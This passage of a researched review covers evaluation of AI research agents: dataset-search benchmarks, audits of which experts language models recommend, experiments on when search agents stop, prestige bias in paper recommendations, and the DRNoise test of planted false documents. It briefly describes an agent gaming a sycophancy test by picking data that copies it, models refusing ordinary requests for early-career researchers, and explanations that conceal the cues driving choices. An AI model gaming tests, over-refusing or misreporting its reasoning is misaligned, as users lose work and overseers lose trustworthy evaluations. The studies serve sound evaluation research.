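AgenticDS scored 0.615 on nDCG@10. Claude Code and Codex, two general-purpose agents that the researchers also ran on GLM-5.2, scored 0.517 and 0.514. Keyword search scored 0.472. Without the Critic, AgenticDS's score dropped by 0.149, to slightly below keyword search, so most of its advantage depended on checking the candidates after finding them.

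HuDS-Bench may favour AgenticDS, because the researchers built part of it from the same network of links that AgenticDS follows. That can't explain the whole lead, since AgenticDS still scored 0.531 without following links. AgenticDS also depends on the quality of its language model. With GLM-4-9B, a much smaller model, it did no better than keyword search.

### Did better matches produce better models?

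The second experiment used three requests for training data, one each for mathematics, programming and medicine. Chen, Zhou and colleagues took the top five datasets from each of five search systems and drew up to 2,000 examples from each eligible dataset. They used these to train three models of seven or eight billion parameters: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Olmo-3-7B-Instruct. Every system had the same data limit, training method and range of possible settings, so only the choice of datasets differed.

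If *f* is the original model, A the selected data and m_B the score on benchmark B, the value of a selection is the average improvement:

U = average over B of [m_B(*f* trained on A) − m_B(*f*)]

The tests were four mathematics benchmarks, two programming benchmarks and two medical ones. The scores below are averages over the three models, out of 100:

| Search system | nDCG@10 on HuDS-Bench | Mathematics | Programming | Medicine | Average |
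|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 35.3 | 42.1 | 53.1 | 43.5 |
| AgenticDS | 0.615 | 49.8 | 49.6 | 59.0 | 52.8 |
| Claude Code | 0.517 | 42.4 | 47.0 | 58.5 | 49.3 |
| Codex | 0.514 | 41.1 | 46.2 | 57.7 | 48.3 |
| Keyword search with re-ranking | 0.492 | 41.1 | 44.9 | 58.1 | 48.0 |
| Keyword search combined with search by meaning | 0.489 | 46.0 | 49.2 | 54.1 | 49.8 |

The system that was best at matching datasets to requests also produced the best models in all three subjects. The weakest of the five at matching, however, came second after training, ahead of both general-purpose agents. The differences among the four systems below first place are too small to be statistically reliable, and the results do not show that every improvement in matching improves the trained models.

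The comparison is also indirect, because the match scores are averages over 200 requests, while the training results come from only three. A more direct test would measure both match and training effect for the same lists.

AgenticDS's lead over each rival is statistically significant if the nine combinations of subject and model count as separate tests. But the three models in each subject were trained on the same selected data, and nobody repeated the training to see how much the results vary by chance. If each subject counts once, even a win in all three gives a p-value of 0.25. The lead was 3.9 points in mathematics but less than half a point in the other two subjects.

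A smaller result may help explain why match and effect can differ. When the researchers hid the sample rows from the Critic, its match score fell by only 0.017, but the trained models' average fell by 1.4 points, the second-largest drop among the five parts of the system they removed in turn. This is weak evidence, because the uncertainty is almost as large as the 1.4-point drop, but it makes sense that a few real rows would reveal more about how well a dataset trains a model than about whether it fits a description.

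### Scoring a choice by its consequence

Scoring a dataset by its effect gives full credit to an obscure one that improves the model, even if nobody thought to list it in an answer key. A bad choice can also score below zero, whereas a match score can't show that using no data would have been better. The medical data from the combined keyword and meaning search, for example, lowered the average on MedQA, a test of medical exam questions, from 51.4 to 49.4.

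Unlike foraging models that add up separate values, the method also measures the combined value of the datasets. Training on all five at once accounts for any overlap between them and for any that are useful only in combination.

An agent that can train a model after every choice could succeed by trial and error, with little judgment. *DataSense-Bench* (2026) prevents this by requiring the agent to make all its choices before it sees any results. The agent receives a pool of other AI agents' recorded attempts at tasks, chooses five separate groups of recordings, and predicts how useful each group will be as training data. The testers then train the same small model on each group and measure its skill at using software tools or a computer's command line. Comparing the results with the predictions shows whether the agent knows which of its choices are good.

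All these designs suit training data best. A geoscientist choosing a rainfall record wants a sound conclusion about rainfall, and there may be no quick way to score that. But testers can check the answers to some questions about data. *LLM-Based Multi-Agent Blackboard System for Information Discovery in Data Science* (2025) describes tests in which an agent must find the right files in a large collection and use them to answer a question. The nearest equivalent for papers is to remove the literature review step from an automated researcher and see whether its results get worse.

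A dataset's effect also depends on which model uses it and how. In the mathematics experiment, the data AgenticDS chose raised Llama's score by 25 points but Olmo's by less than 4, because Olmo was already much better at mathematics. *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier* (2025) compares two large text collections, DCLM and FineWeb-edu. Models trained from scratch on DCLM scored 53.4 on a broad knowledge test, against 42.9 for FineWeb-edu. When an already trained model looked things up in the collections instead, it scored slightly higher with FineWeb-edu (75.2) than with DCLM (74.5).

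A single outcome measure may also favor data that resembles the test. This is a serious weakness in DatasetResearch, where the original dataset supplies both the test questions and the training data used to get the top score. A close imitation of the original will tend to do well even if a model learns nothing from it that is useful elsewhere. AgenticDS's tests are separate from the requested data, but the mathematics request was for competition problems with answers in a marked box, much like some of the test problems. Part of the improvement could come from learning the expected format.

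An agent trying to make a model less sycophantic could exploit the same weakness by choosing examples that closely copy the sycophancy test. The model would score better on the test but might still flatter users in ordinary conversation. To catch this, a tester could add a second sycophancy test that the agent hasn't seen, in a different format. The tester could also check that the model's other abilities haven't suffered.

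## Choosing experts: audits of whom language models recommend

The effect of an expert's advice is much harder to measure than the effect of a dataset, so most tests of how well language models recommend experts only check the names against publication records.

### Four checks on a recommended expert

A tester could check whether each recommended person exists, works on the subject, knows the answer to the question, and adds something the others don't. Famous people can pass the first two checks without knowing the answer or adding anything new to the group.

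Suppose an assistant working on the sycophancy brief suspects that a popular sycophancy test has some faulty questions. There are in fact nine, and the assistant could suggest asking any of five people (all invented):

| Person | Has published on sycophancy | Faulty questions the person knows about | New to someone who has already asked the student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director of a large AI lab | Yes | None | None |
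| The director's usual co-author | Yes | None | None |
| Doctoral student who wrote the test | Yes | 1 to 7 | – |
| The student's supervisor | Yes | 1 to 4 | None |
| Engineer who translated the test | No | 8 and 9 | 8 and 9 |

The best pair is the student and the engineer, even though the engineer has never published on sycophancy and so would fail a check against publication records. The director and the co-author would make an impressive list, but neither could identify a faulty question.

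How much a person adds depends on who else is on the list. If K(S) is the number of faulty questions that group S can identify together, person *x* adds K(S with *x*) − K(S). Once the assistant has asked the student, the supervisor would add 7 − 7 = 0 and the engineer would add 9 − 7 = 2.

### Asking models to name physicists

Barolo, Valentin and colleagues (2025), in *Whose Name Comes Up?*, asked six models to recommend physicists. The models were Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 (each with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters), Gemma 2 9B and Mixtral 8x7B. The researchers asked for the top 5 or top 100 experts, for physicists from a given subfield, period or career stage, and for "statistical twins" of a given person, meaning physicists with a similar record. They repeated each request three times a day for a month and checked the names against 468,090 authors published in American Physical Society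 (APS) journals.

Most models named real APS authors more than 80% of the time when asked for top experts or for people from a particular subfield or period. They were much worse at also giving a paper by each person in the subfield. For condensed matter physics, 92% of the larger Llama 3 model's names were real, but only 28% came with a real paper by that person in that subfield, the best result of any model. For physics education research, a much smaller subfield, 90% of the same model's names were real and none came with a correct paper. The paper check is strict because a model could name the right person and still get the paper's identifier wrong.

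In a sequel with the same main title, Espín-Noboa and Méndez (2026), in *Whose Name Comes Up?*, put similar requests to 22 models, most of them newer. These included DeepSeek-V3.1, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, Grok 4 Fast and gpt-oss, along with versions of Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen. For requests about a subfield, Espín-Noboa and Méndez looked up whether the person had ever published in it. The averages over all the models were:

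| Request | Names that match a real APS author | Names that meet the specific condition |
|---|---|---|
| Condensed matter physics | 90% | 59% |
| Physics education research | 82% | 48% |
| Active in the 1950s | 97% | 77% |
| Active in the 2000s | 89% | 77% |
| Early-career | 73% | 15% |
| Senior | 90% | 80% |

Like the older models, the newer ones could usually name a real physicist, but that person often did not fit the request. This gap was by far the largest for early-career researchers.

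Even the check that a recommended person exists has flaws. Espín-Noboa and Méndez accepted a name if it matched any APS author, so an invented physicist with a common name could pass. The APS records also end in 2020, so a physicist who first published there in 2021 would count as nonexistent. This cutoff makes the models look somewhat worse at finding newcomers than they are.

Sánchez-Guzmán, Eberhard and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Name Comes Up?*, extended the audits beyond physics. They sent 928,800 queries to 43 models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 and Qwen3, and checked the answers against records of 6.7 million researchers in six disciplines. Of the real researchers the models named, the share working mainly in the requested field fell by about 42 percentage points when the models were asked for ten names instead of one, and by 30 points when they were asked for five.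 An assistant that lengthens its list of experts is therefore likely to add people from the wrong field.

Asking for senior instead of junior professors raised the share of recommended people at the right career stage by about 33 percentage points, so the problem with early-career researchers isn't limited to physics. The models did about equally well on every measure whether the prompt described a doctoral student looking for an adviser or a director looking for people to hire.

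### The pull of famous names

Barolo and colleagues found that all six models favoured productive, highly cited and senior physicists. When the models were asked for the top five, the average person they recommended ranked above the 90th percentile of APS authors for both publications and citations. US-based researchers made up about 30% of the APS population but more than half of the recommendations.

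Nearly half of the people Gemma 2 recommended were Nobel laureates, compared with about 0.03% of academics. This share is less extreme than it sounds, because Gemma gave usable answers to only a few of the requests, and two of these were for the top five physicists and for influential physicists of the 1950s. Laureates are a sensible answer to both.

The preference for highly cited people persisted in the newer models. Espín-Noboa and Méndez divided physicists into four tiers by citations: the bottom half, the next 30%, the next 15% and the top 5%. If p_f is the share of a list in tier *f* and q_f is that tier's share of all physicists, then

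parity = 1 − ½ Σ |p_f − q_f|, summing over the four tiers

A list that mirrors the whole profession scores 1, and a list drawn entirely from the top 5% scores 0.05. The 22 models averaged between 0.31 and 0.44. Making a typical list mirror the profession would mean replacing more than half of its names, mostly with less-cited people.

When Espín-Noboa and Méndez turned on web search for the two Gemini models, the recommended names were at least as likely to be real, but the people had slightly more similar careers and were less diverse in gender and ethnicity, as inferred from their names. This may be because senior researchers and those in rich countries tend to be more visible online.

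Similar careers don't necessarily mean similar knowledge, so Espín-Noboa and Méndez also checked whether the people on each list had written papers together. Their score is 0 if nobody on the list has co-authored with anyone else on it, and 1 if co-authorship links everyone. A single pair of co-authors among five names scores 0.17. The average for top-five lists was 0.03, so most of these lists had no such pair. Barolo and colleagues found that older models often put co-authors together in their top five, but the two audits used different measures, which may explain the difference even if the models haven't changed. In both audits, requests for people similar to a famous scientist produced relatively well-connected lists.

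This is the closest the audits come to checking whether each person adds something. It is indirect, since two strangers may give the same advice and two co-authors may have done different parts of a project.

### Gender, race and country

In *Who Gets Recommended?*, Tian, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT-4o, Claude and the Chinese model GLM for 50 important papers and 50 important scholars in each of four areas of AI. They found no evidence that the models disproportionately recommended scholars who were men, white or from developed countries. Barolo and colleagues, by contrast, found that models over-represented physicists with names perceived as white and under-represented those with names perceived as Asian.

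Much of the disagreement may come from using different comparison groups. Barolo and colleagues compared the recommendations with everyone who had published in APS journals. Tian and colleagues compared them with a list of important scholars, compiled by sorting on citations and then screening by hand. If citations already favour some groups, a model that reproduces that imbalance will look biased in the first comparison and fair in the second.

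The paper recommendations were poor, with a precision of 20% for Claude, 15% for ChatGPT-4o and 3% for GLM. Tian and colleagues also counted any paper with fewer than 100 citations as false, so models got no credit for good but obscure papers. They had planned to include interdisciplinary topics such as AI in healthcare, but dropped them because most of the papers the models suggested for them were fake. Open briefs often lead to interdisciplinary topics like these.

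### Remembering who works with whom

Choosing people who know different things requires some idea of who works with whom. To test how well models remember this, Kalhor and Mashhadi (2025), in *Remembering Unequally*, asked DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Scout and Mixtral 8x7B to list researchers' co-authors without searching the web. They chose 1,596 researchers from ten disciplines and eight world regions, about half with many citations for their group and half with few.

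The score was the share of known co-authors whose surnames appeared in the model's list. All three models scored significantly higher for highly cited researchers, roughly twice as high overall. Kalhor and Mashhadi attribute this to repetition in the training data, because the same names recur in the reference lists of many papers. Clinical medicine was an exception, with no significant difference between the two groups.

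The matching was loose enough to count "Zhang" and "Chang" as the same surname, so the scores are probably too high. The answer key also depends on the database. OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research, listed about 172 co-authors per person, while Google Scholar listed about 15. But the gap between highly cited and less-cited researchers appeared with both databases.

A model that relies on memory is therefore more likely to notice that two famous researchers belong to the same circle than that two obscure ones do. Every researcher in this test had at least about 100 citations, so links between newcomers may be even harder for it to notice. It could look up their publications instead of relying on memory.

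### Where the correct answers come from

Research on finding experts is much older than language models, and establishing who the experts are has always been difficult. *ExpertSeer* (2015) describes a system that recommends experts from a digital library. To check it, the researchers entered 20 terms from computer science and looked at the top five names for each. They considered someone a likely expert if that person had more than 500 citations and a homepage containing the term.

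Five names failed the homepage check, but four were experts whose homepages used a synonym. The fifth, Christof Koch, had co-authored highly cited papers on chip design in the 1990s but was better known for other work. He counts as an expert if the user wants someone who knows the field's history, but may not if the user wants someone who knows its current problems. The citation threshold also biases the answer key toward senior researchers, since few newcomers have 500 citations.

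Reviewer assignment is a similar task, in which an editor has to find people able to judge a manuscript. *OmniReview* (2026) is a benchmark built from 202,756 review records of the publisher Frontiers. It links these records to two databases of researchers, for a total of about 2.29 million candidates. Four tasks test endorsement, suppression, preference and qualification. The answer keys are based on who reviewed papers in the past and what each candidate has published.

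Past assignments are closer to the real decision than a citation count, because an editor chose that person for that manuscript. But the records show reviews by only about 150,000 of the candidates, or 7%. An answer key based on assignments alone would give no credit for recommending a better reviewer whom no editor had asked. *OmniReview* acknowledges that past assignments and publications are only proxies for suitability. It also builds the candidates' profiles and the publication-based labels from the same snapshot of the data, so a system may score well on those labels partly by recovering how they were defined.

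A tester could instead ask researchers to rate their own ability to answer a particular question. Self-ratings get closer to what a person knows, including unpublished knowledge, but some people overrate themselves and others underrate themselves. The tester could also ask people in the field whom they would consult. Their nominations could identify the engineer who translated the sycophancy test, though they may favour people with many acquaintances. The physics audits used neither method. Espín-Noboa and Méndez write that bibliometric records capture relevance only weakly and recommend combining them with expert judgment.

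### Is seniority a fair signal?

Low parity on citations is not an error in itself, and one could object that the audits treat good judgment as bias. Senior researchers have usually seen more approaches fail, and they often know whom to ask when they can't answer a question themselves. A long publication record is also evidence that a stranger can check. Barolo and colleagues asked for "leading scientists", so a list that mirrored the whole profession, including people who had published one paper decades ago, would have been a bad answer.

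This defence works for general questions, such as which research directions have already failed. It is weaker for specific ones, because the person who ran an experiment or built a dataset is often a student or junior engineer. Citations also take years to accumulate, so they are a poor guide to who understands a new method. Espín-Noboa told Computer Weekly that the audits began partly to check whether language models could improve on Google Scholar, for instance by including scientists who have no profile there.

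The requests for early-career researchers are the best evidence against the defence that models recommend senior people only because they are more useful. If that were so, the models should have named junior people when users explicitly asked for them, but only 15% of the names they gave belonged to people at the right career stage. Asking for less-cited physicists led to more refusals and a smaller share of real names. The models seem to have too little information about less prominent people to recommend them reliably, whether or not they also favour seniority.

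The audits can't show how much a model relies on reputation when it has good information about everyone. Measuring that would require an experiment that varies a person's prestige while holding the rest of their record fixed. *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation* (Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues, 2026) did this for papers.

None of these audits includes the strongest models of late 2026, which may know more about obscure researchers or be better at looking them up.

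### Deciding whether to ask anyone

Human reviewers find some of their sources through contacts, but asking takes up another person's time, so a good assistant should sometimes decide against it. In all of these audits, researchers asked the models for names, so none of the audits tests whether a model can decide when to consult someone or measures what a consultation added. Espín-Noboa and Méndez suggest that future audits could measure, among other things, the effect on later decisions.

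Their audit included requests with no sensible answer, such as physicists with a scholarly record like Kamala Harris's. The models refused nearly 80% of the time when the person to match was a politician. But they also refused 65% of the time when asked for early-career physicists, so a refusal did not reliably show that a model had detected a pointless request.

To test the decision properly, an experimenter could run each research task with and without the consultation, whichever the agent had chosen. The value of asking is then

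V = score with the consultation − score without it − cost of asking

Suppose the agent has found faulty questions 1 to 3 in the sycophancy test by itself, each faulty question earns one point, and each consultation deducts two. Asking the student brings the total found to seven, so V = 7 − 3 − 2 = 2. Asking the supervisor brings it to only four, so V = 4 − 3 − 2 = −1, and the agent would do better to carry on alone. Asking the director gives V = −2. The test would need plenty of cases like the last two, where V is negative, or an agent that always asked for help would get full marks. To avoid interrupting real experts for every run, the experimenter could record their answers to a wide range of questions in advance and let the agent "consult" the recordings.

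## Experiments on stopping, authority cues and misleading evidence

Running a task with and without a consultation is a controlled experiment, in which one feature changes and everything else stays the same. The same approach can show what makes an agent stop searching, prefer one paper to another or believe a document. A benchmark score can't show this, because agents that behave very differently can get the same score. For example, an agent that always stops after six searches may answer as many questions as one that stops when its searches stop finding anything useful, and the difference appears only when an experimenter changes the conditions.

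### Recognising a dead source and leaving it

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, built a search tool that they could make fail. Agents used it to answer questions that require facts from two Wikipedia paragraphs, and each question had its own collection of ten paragraphs. An agent had eight actions, including its final answer. When the tool failed, it returned a paragraph from another question's collection. In some runs it never failed, in some it always failed, and in others it recovered after one, two or three bad results or began to fail at the third result. An agent would therefore do badly overall if it always gave up at the first bad result or never gave up.

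After each result, the researchers copied the conversation and asked the agent in the copy whether the result was useful. The question never appeared in the original conversation, so it couldn't affect the search. Every agent whose judgments they recorded called a failing tool's results useless at least 97% of the time. Most of the agents also recognised a useful paragraph when they first saw one, so they weren't just calling everything useless.

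Qwen3-8B, a model with eight billion parameters, and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly kept searching after judging five results in a row useless. Qwen3-8B answered at that point on only 1 of 292 questions, and Haiku on 1 of 284. When the researchers forced Haiku to answer then, it was right on 114 of the 284, presumably from memory.

Perhaps the agents expected the tool to recover. To check, the researchers asked three of the models to estimate their chances of success if they continued and if they answered immediately. The estimates were wrong in different directions for different models, and the models often didn't act on them. Llama-3.1-8B answered at only 32 of the 595 points where its own estimates favoured answering immediately.

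### What changes the stopping point

An agent that stops late will have seen many useless results by then, even if it is only counting steps. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared decisions at the same step:

Δ = P(answer, if every result so far was useless) − P(answer, if the latest was useless but an earlier one was useful)

Suppose an agent has seen four results. If it answers 30% of the time when all four were useless and 10% of the time when the second was useful, Δ is 0.20. An agent whose decision to stop depends only on time has a Δ of zero. A negative Δ is harder to interpret, since an agent that has already found something useful has a good reason to answer. In a separate analysis that allowed for this, the three smallest models' chance of answering fell by one or two percentage points with each further useless result.

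The researchers then changed the instructions one step at a time. The table gives results for two of the models, with success averaged over the six patterns of failure:

| Change | Qwen3-8B: success | Qwen3-8B: Δ | Qwen3-32B: success | Qwen3-32B: Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.8% | −0.06 | 50.9% | −0.07 |
| Permission to answer from memory | 42.3% | −0.32 | 51.7% | +0.01 |
| Permission and a stated budget | 46.4% | −0.20 | 58.1% | 0.00 |
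| Permission, budget and a price per call | 45.8% | −0.19 | 57.5% | +0.09 |
| Permission and a written rule to answer after five useless results | 43.9% | −0.18 | 52.6% | +0.08 |
| The same rule, enforced by software | 47.4% | +0.33 | 57.2% | +0.33 |

Permission led Qwen3-8B to answer too early. When the tool was going to recover after three failures, the model answered 55% of questions before seeing any real result. Permission barely changed the behavior of two other small models.

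When the researchers stated a budget, they showed the agents how many actions remained and told them that an unanswered question counted as wrong. On questions where a tool failed, the three models with seven or eight billion parameters then gave most of their answers on the last possible action. When the researchers doubled the budget, the median answer moved from the eighth action to the sixteenth. Qwen3-8B's tool calls per question rose from 5.8 to 12.0, while its success rate with a failing tool went from 20% to 18%.

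Waiting for the deadline is reasonable when extra searches don't lower the score, so the researchers also set a penalty of 0.05 points per call, against 1 point for a correct answer. The small models still waited. Claude Haiku 4.5 responded strongly and answered nearly every question, but when it stopped didn't depend on the evidence. Its success rate rose from 52% to 66%, higher than the 61% it reached under the enforced rule. Part of that lead may come from a formatting fix that only the later runs had. Stating a penalty may be enough for someone who only wants more correct answers from Haiku.

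Neither writing the rule into the instructions nor showing three of the models a running count of their useless results did much to tie stopping to the evidence. The count raised Qwen2.5-7B's success from 19% to 36%, but that model gained by stopping early regardless of what it had found. Only enforcing the rule made every model's stopping follow the evidence. After five useless judgments in a row, the software around the model removed the search options and left only the final answer. This design guarantees a positive Δ, so the change in success is more informative. Success rose by 3 to 10 percentage points for the four open models and Haiku. The stopping point also did not change when the budget doubled.

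The number five suits this experiment because the tool recovered after at most three failures or not at all. In another test, the tool recovered after five failures, and enforcing the rule cut Qwen3-8B's success rate from 41% to 20%.

### Searching after the answer is within reach

An agent can also keep using a source that works for too long. In *When Should Multi-Round RAG Stop?*, Luo (2026) studied Search-R1, a seven-billion-parameter model trained to search using rewards for correct answers. Before each search, Luo used a separate prompt to generate an answer to the question from the material gathered so far. The agent never saw that answer.

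The agent made 523 searches across 200 questions. It made 143 of them (27%), spread over 70 questions, when the material it had already gathered produced the correct answer. The extra searches only wasted effort on 60 of those questions, where the agent still finished with the right answer, but it finished with a wrong answer on the other ten.

Someone who knew the answers could have cut 131 searches without losing a correct result, but it is much harder to know when to stop without them. Luo trained a small model to decide when to stop and tested it on 800 new questions. The model cut searches by 3.7%, from 2,081 to 2,004, and accuracy fell from 44.9% to 44.3%. It stopped the agent early 69 times, including 27 times before the agent could give the right answer.

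### Compared with the foraging rule

Under the marginal value theorem, a forager should leave a patch when its current yield falls to the average for the environment. Five useless results in a row suggest a yield near zero, so a forager with anywhere better to go should leave. In the main experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the model's only alternative was its memory. They also ran a version that is much closer to leaving one patch for another. It added a second search tool, which always worked but which the instructions described as slower and costlier.

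When the first tool always failed, Qwen3-32B switched tools by its fourth action on 95% of questions, Qwen3-8B on 73%, Qwen2.5-7B on 49% and Llama-3.1-8B on only 17%. Llama's success rate was 5%, compared with 50% when the first tool worked. The two Qwen3 models typically switched after one useless result, which is sensible if the alternative is good and not very expensive. The models in the main experiment may therefore have continued partly because they did not yet have evidence for an answer.

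The theorem also implies that a longer search shouldn't by itself change when a forager leaves a patch, because extra time changes neither the patch's yield nor the average. The small models' stopping point moved by eight actions, which is a clear departure from the rule. However, the rule assumes there are other patches to visit, and these agents had none.

Luo's 27% is weaker evidence of bad foraging because it depends on knowing the correct answer. An agent that has the right answer may have good reason to doubt it, and one more search is often worthwhile. *World Models Unlock Optimal Foraging Strategies in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) reports that simulated foragers that learned by trial and error, like language models, also tend to stay too long.

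Most of the models in the two stopping studies were small. Claude Sonnet 5, the most capable of them, was the only one whose stopping partly followed the evidence without help. It still used its whole budget on 29 of the 65 questions where the enforced rule had taken effect in a separate run. Sonnet answered only 100 questions, and neither study included the strongest models of late 2026.

### Same paper, different prestige

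The audits of recommended scholars showed that models favour famous people, but not whether fame itself was the reason. Jinadu and colleagues separated a paper's prestige from its content. They wrote 250 research questions on 25 computer-science topics and paired each question with ten candidate papers. They showed a model each paper's title, abstract, venue, year, citation count and authors, along with the authors' institutions and h-indices, and asked it to recommend one paper. (A researcher's h-index is the largest number *h* such that *h* of their papers have at least *h* citations each.)

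The titles and abstracts never changed, but the researchers presented the metadata in three versions:

- The original version used each paper's real metadata.
- The swapped version exchanged the metadata of prestigious and obscure papers. In one case, a paper from a leading conference with 767 citations traded places with one from a minor journal with 60.
- The boosted version gave middling papers an elite profile. One paper's citations rose from 22 to 110, and its top author's h-index from 4 to 77.

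The experiment used eight models and three sets of instructions, and produced 17,898 usable recommendations. Swapping the metadata changed 39.2% of the recommendations. Rates by model ranged from 22.4% for GPT-5.4 to 63.2% for Llama 3.1 8B. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash were close to GPT-5.4, at 24.8% and 26.9%.

Not all of those changes came from prestige. The models ran with their usual random sampling, so the same prompt can produce different recommendations from one run to the next. The researchers ran each case once and didn't report how often recommendations change when the prompt stays the same. The boosted version changed 21.7% of recommendations, including any changes due to chance, so that figure is a rough upper limit on the random variation. If randomness affects both comparisons equally, the swap itself probably accounts for at least 17 percentage points.

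The choices also suggest a real effect. With real metadata, the most prestigious papers made up 30% of the candidates but received 52% of the recommendations. After the swap, the same papers received 32.5%, although their abstracts were as good as before. The share of recommendations going to the least prestigious papers rose from 12% to 20%.

Strengthening a cue had little overall effect. Models picked boosted papers 27.1% of the time, compared with 25.6% for random choice. Qwen 2.5 picked them 1.43 times as often as chance, but GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked them slightly less often than chance. When a boost changed a recommendation, the new choice had the higher authority score 68% of the time. But after the swap, only 41% of changed recommendations went to a paper with a higher score, so a preference for prestige can't explain all the changes.

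In a pilot experiment, the researchers gave three small models ten copies of one paper that differed only in metadata. Venue influenced the models' choices most, followed by the authors' h-indices and then citations. The authors' institutions hardly mattered.

### Asking a model to ignore prestige

Jinadu and colleagues tried a mild and a strong instruction. The mild one told models to disregard fame, institutions, h-indices and citation counts. The strong one was more emphatic, added venues to the list and told models to judge only the abstract.

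| Instruction | Recommendations changed by the swap | Explanations that mention authority |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 44.2% | 31.6% |
| Mild | 41.9% | 13.4% |
| Strong | 31.4% | 7.6% |

The strong instruction removed about three quarters of the references to authority but less than a third of the changed recommendations. A user who reads only the explanation would therefore think the instruction had nearly solved the problem.

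The mild instruction seems to have backfired on the three most capable models. GPT-5.4's rate rose from 21.2% to 26.0%, and Gemini's and Claude's rose too. The increase is statistically significant for the three together but not for any one of them. The mild wording left out venues, the most influential cue in the pilot, which may be one reason it had so little effect overall.

Neither instruction had much effect on the boosted comparison, which went from 21.8% under the neutral wording to 21.0% under the strong one. Jinadu and colleagues conclude that instructions protect against swapped prestige but not inflated prestige. However, most of the changes in the boosted comparison may have been random, in which case no instruction could have removed them. Running each prompt twice would show which explanation is right.

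### When it makes sense to follow authority

Authors write their own abstracts, but a paper's venue adds some independent information because reviewers there have read the whole paper. If a model can read only the abstracts and two look equally relevant, choosing the paper from the stricter venue is reasonable.

Suppose 80% of papers from a strict venue hold up, compared with 60% from a lax one. An agent has one paper from each, and the strict venue's paper has a 60% chance of being relevant to the brief, while the lax venue's paper has a 90% chance. If soundness and relevance are independent, the probability of being both is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 for the strict venue's paper and 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 for the lax venue's. The agent should therefore read the lax venue's paper first. If both papers were equally likely to be relevant, it should start with the strict venue's. An agent should use authority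 to choose between papers whose content is similarly relevant, but not to override a clear difference in content.

Nobody rated how relevant the papers were, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the models behaved this way. The 39.2% figure would be much less worrying if most of the changed recommendations were between nearly equal papers. Jinadu and colleagues count any change as bias because the user asked for the paper that best addressed the question, and they exempt cases where the user asks for highly cited work. But swapping the metadata also breaks the usual connection between venue and quality, so a model that relied on venue as a generally sound cue would look biased.

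A search agent has less reason than these models had to rely on a paper's venue, because it can open the paper. After reading the methods and results, it learns little more from the venue.

### One false document

Prestige may only change which of several decent papers an agent reads, whereas a false document can lead it to a wrong conclusion. *DRNoise* (2026) uses 100 tasks to test the effect of adding one such document to a collection. In one task, the agent must find which supplier had a current safety certificate on a certain date and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. No document states the answer, so the agent has to combine directories, certificate records and delivery logs. Two separate sets of records lead to the same supplier.

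Each agent did every task twice, once with the original collection and once with one document added to it. For the supplier task, the added document was a short trade-magazine review that named the wrong company as meeting both conditions. All the true records remained available.

| Model | Correct without the false document | Correct with it | Correct answers replaced by the planted one |
|---|---|---|---|
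| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% | 98.1% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% | 80.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.0% | 5.7% | 61.3% |

Accuracy fell by 66 to 88 percentage points for the four models that could already do the tasks. The last column covers only tasks that the model had solved with the original collection, so a lack of ability doesn't explain the errors.

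GPT-5.4 did little to look for a refutation of the false document. When the document was present, it made an average of 4.5 searches per task instead of 7.1, and it retrieved a complete set of the true records on 16 tasks instead of 45. Its searches found at least one true record as well as the false document on every task, so it usually had a reason to look further but stopped anyway.

In a few cases, the retrieved text already contained evidence that refuted the false document. On another supplier task, GPT-5.4 retrieved a record of a shipment that was due at 11:30 and arrived at 12:06, which ruled out the company named in the false document. It retrieved the same record again two searches later and still gave that company as its answer. *DRNoise* presents this as a hand-picked example, so it doesn't show how common such errors are.

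Several variations on the experiment with GPT-5.4 help locate the problem. In the run used for comparison, GPT-5.4 solved 12 tasks with the false document present.

- A general instruction to verify the answer raised this to 28.
- A warning that summaries may conflict with the underlying records raised it to 67, but this almost describes the trap.
- Replacing one set of records with a document that stated the true answer raised it to 63.
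- Giving the model all the records at once, so that it didn't have to search, raised it to 91.

GPT-5.4 can therefore usually reconcile the evidence when given all of it. Its main weakness is judging when it has seen enough. This is consistent with the stopping experiments, in which agents kept searching when nothing looked like an answer, although here an agent stopped soon after something did.

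GPT-5.4 replaced a correct answer with the planted one 84% of the time when the false claim came from a trade magazine, 83% when it came from an official audit report, and 54% when it came from an anonymous forum post. The forum post also stated its claim less confidently, so we can't tell whether the source or the hedging caused the lower rate.

It is sometimes reasonable for agents to trust a direct statement. Most trade-magazine reports of this kind are probably true, and reconstructing each one from delivery logs would take too long. In *DRNoise*, the document that states an answer directly is always false, so the test penalizes a habit that often saves time. The habit is much harder to defend when a mistake would have serious consequences or when the agent has already retrieved a record that contradicts the claim.

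### From known answers to open briefs

The stopping studies and *DRNoise* use questions with one known answer. *DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) is a little closer to open research because many of its 900 prompts ask for a complete list. The agent has to decide when the list is finished, which means judging whether there are no more items or it just hasn't found them. Some agents stopped too early, and others padded their lists with doubtful items. However, people had still fixed the correct lists in advance.

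Measures that compare an agent with itself are the most likely to work on an open brief, because they don't need an answer key. Δ uses the agent's own judgments of what was useful, and the metadata swap compares its choices before and after the change. Luo's count of unnecessary searches does need an answer key, because it depends on knowing when the agent had enough information to answer correctly.

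The rule of leaving after five useless results probably wouldn't transfer to choosing papers. An unrelated Wikipedia paragraph is useless whatever the agent believes, but an agent that blames sycophancy on the training data would wrongly see a paper on a model's internal activity as useless. If it rejected five such papers in a row, an enforced rule would make it abandon the literature it most needed. Agents already found results harder to judge when Zhang and colleagues used paragraphs that were on topic but lacked the necessary facts. They called these useless between 76% and 97% of the time, depending on the model.

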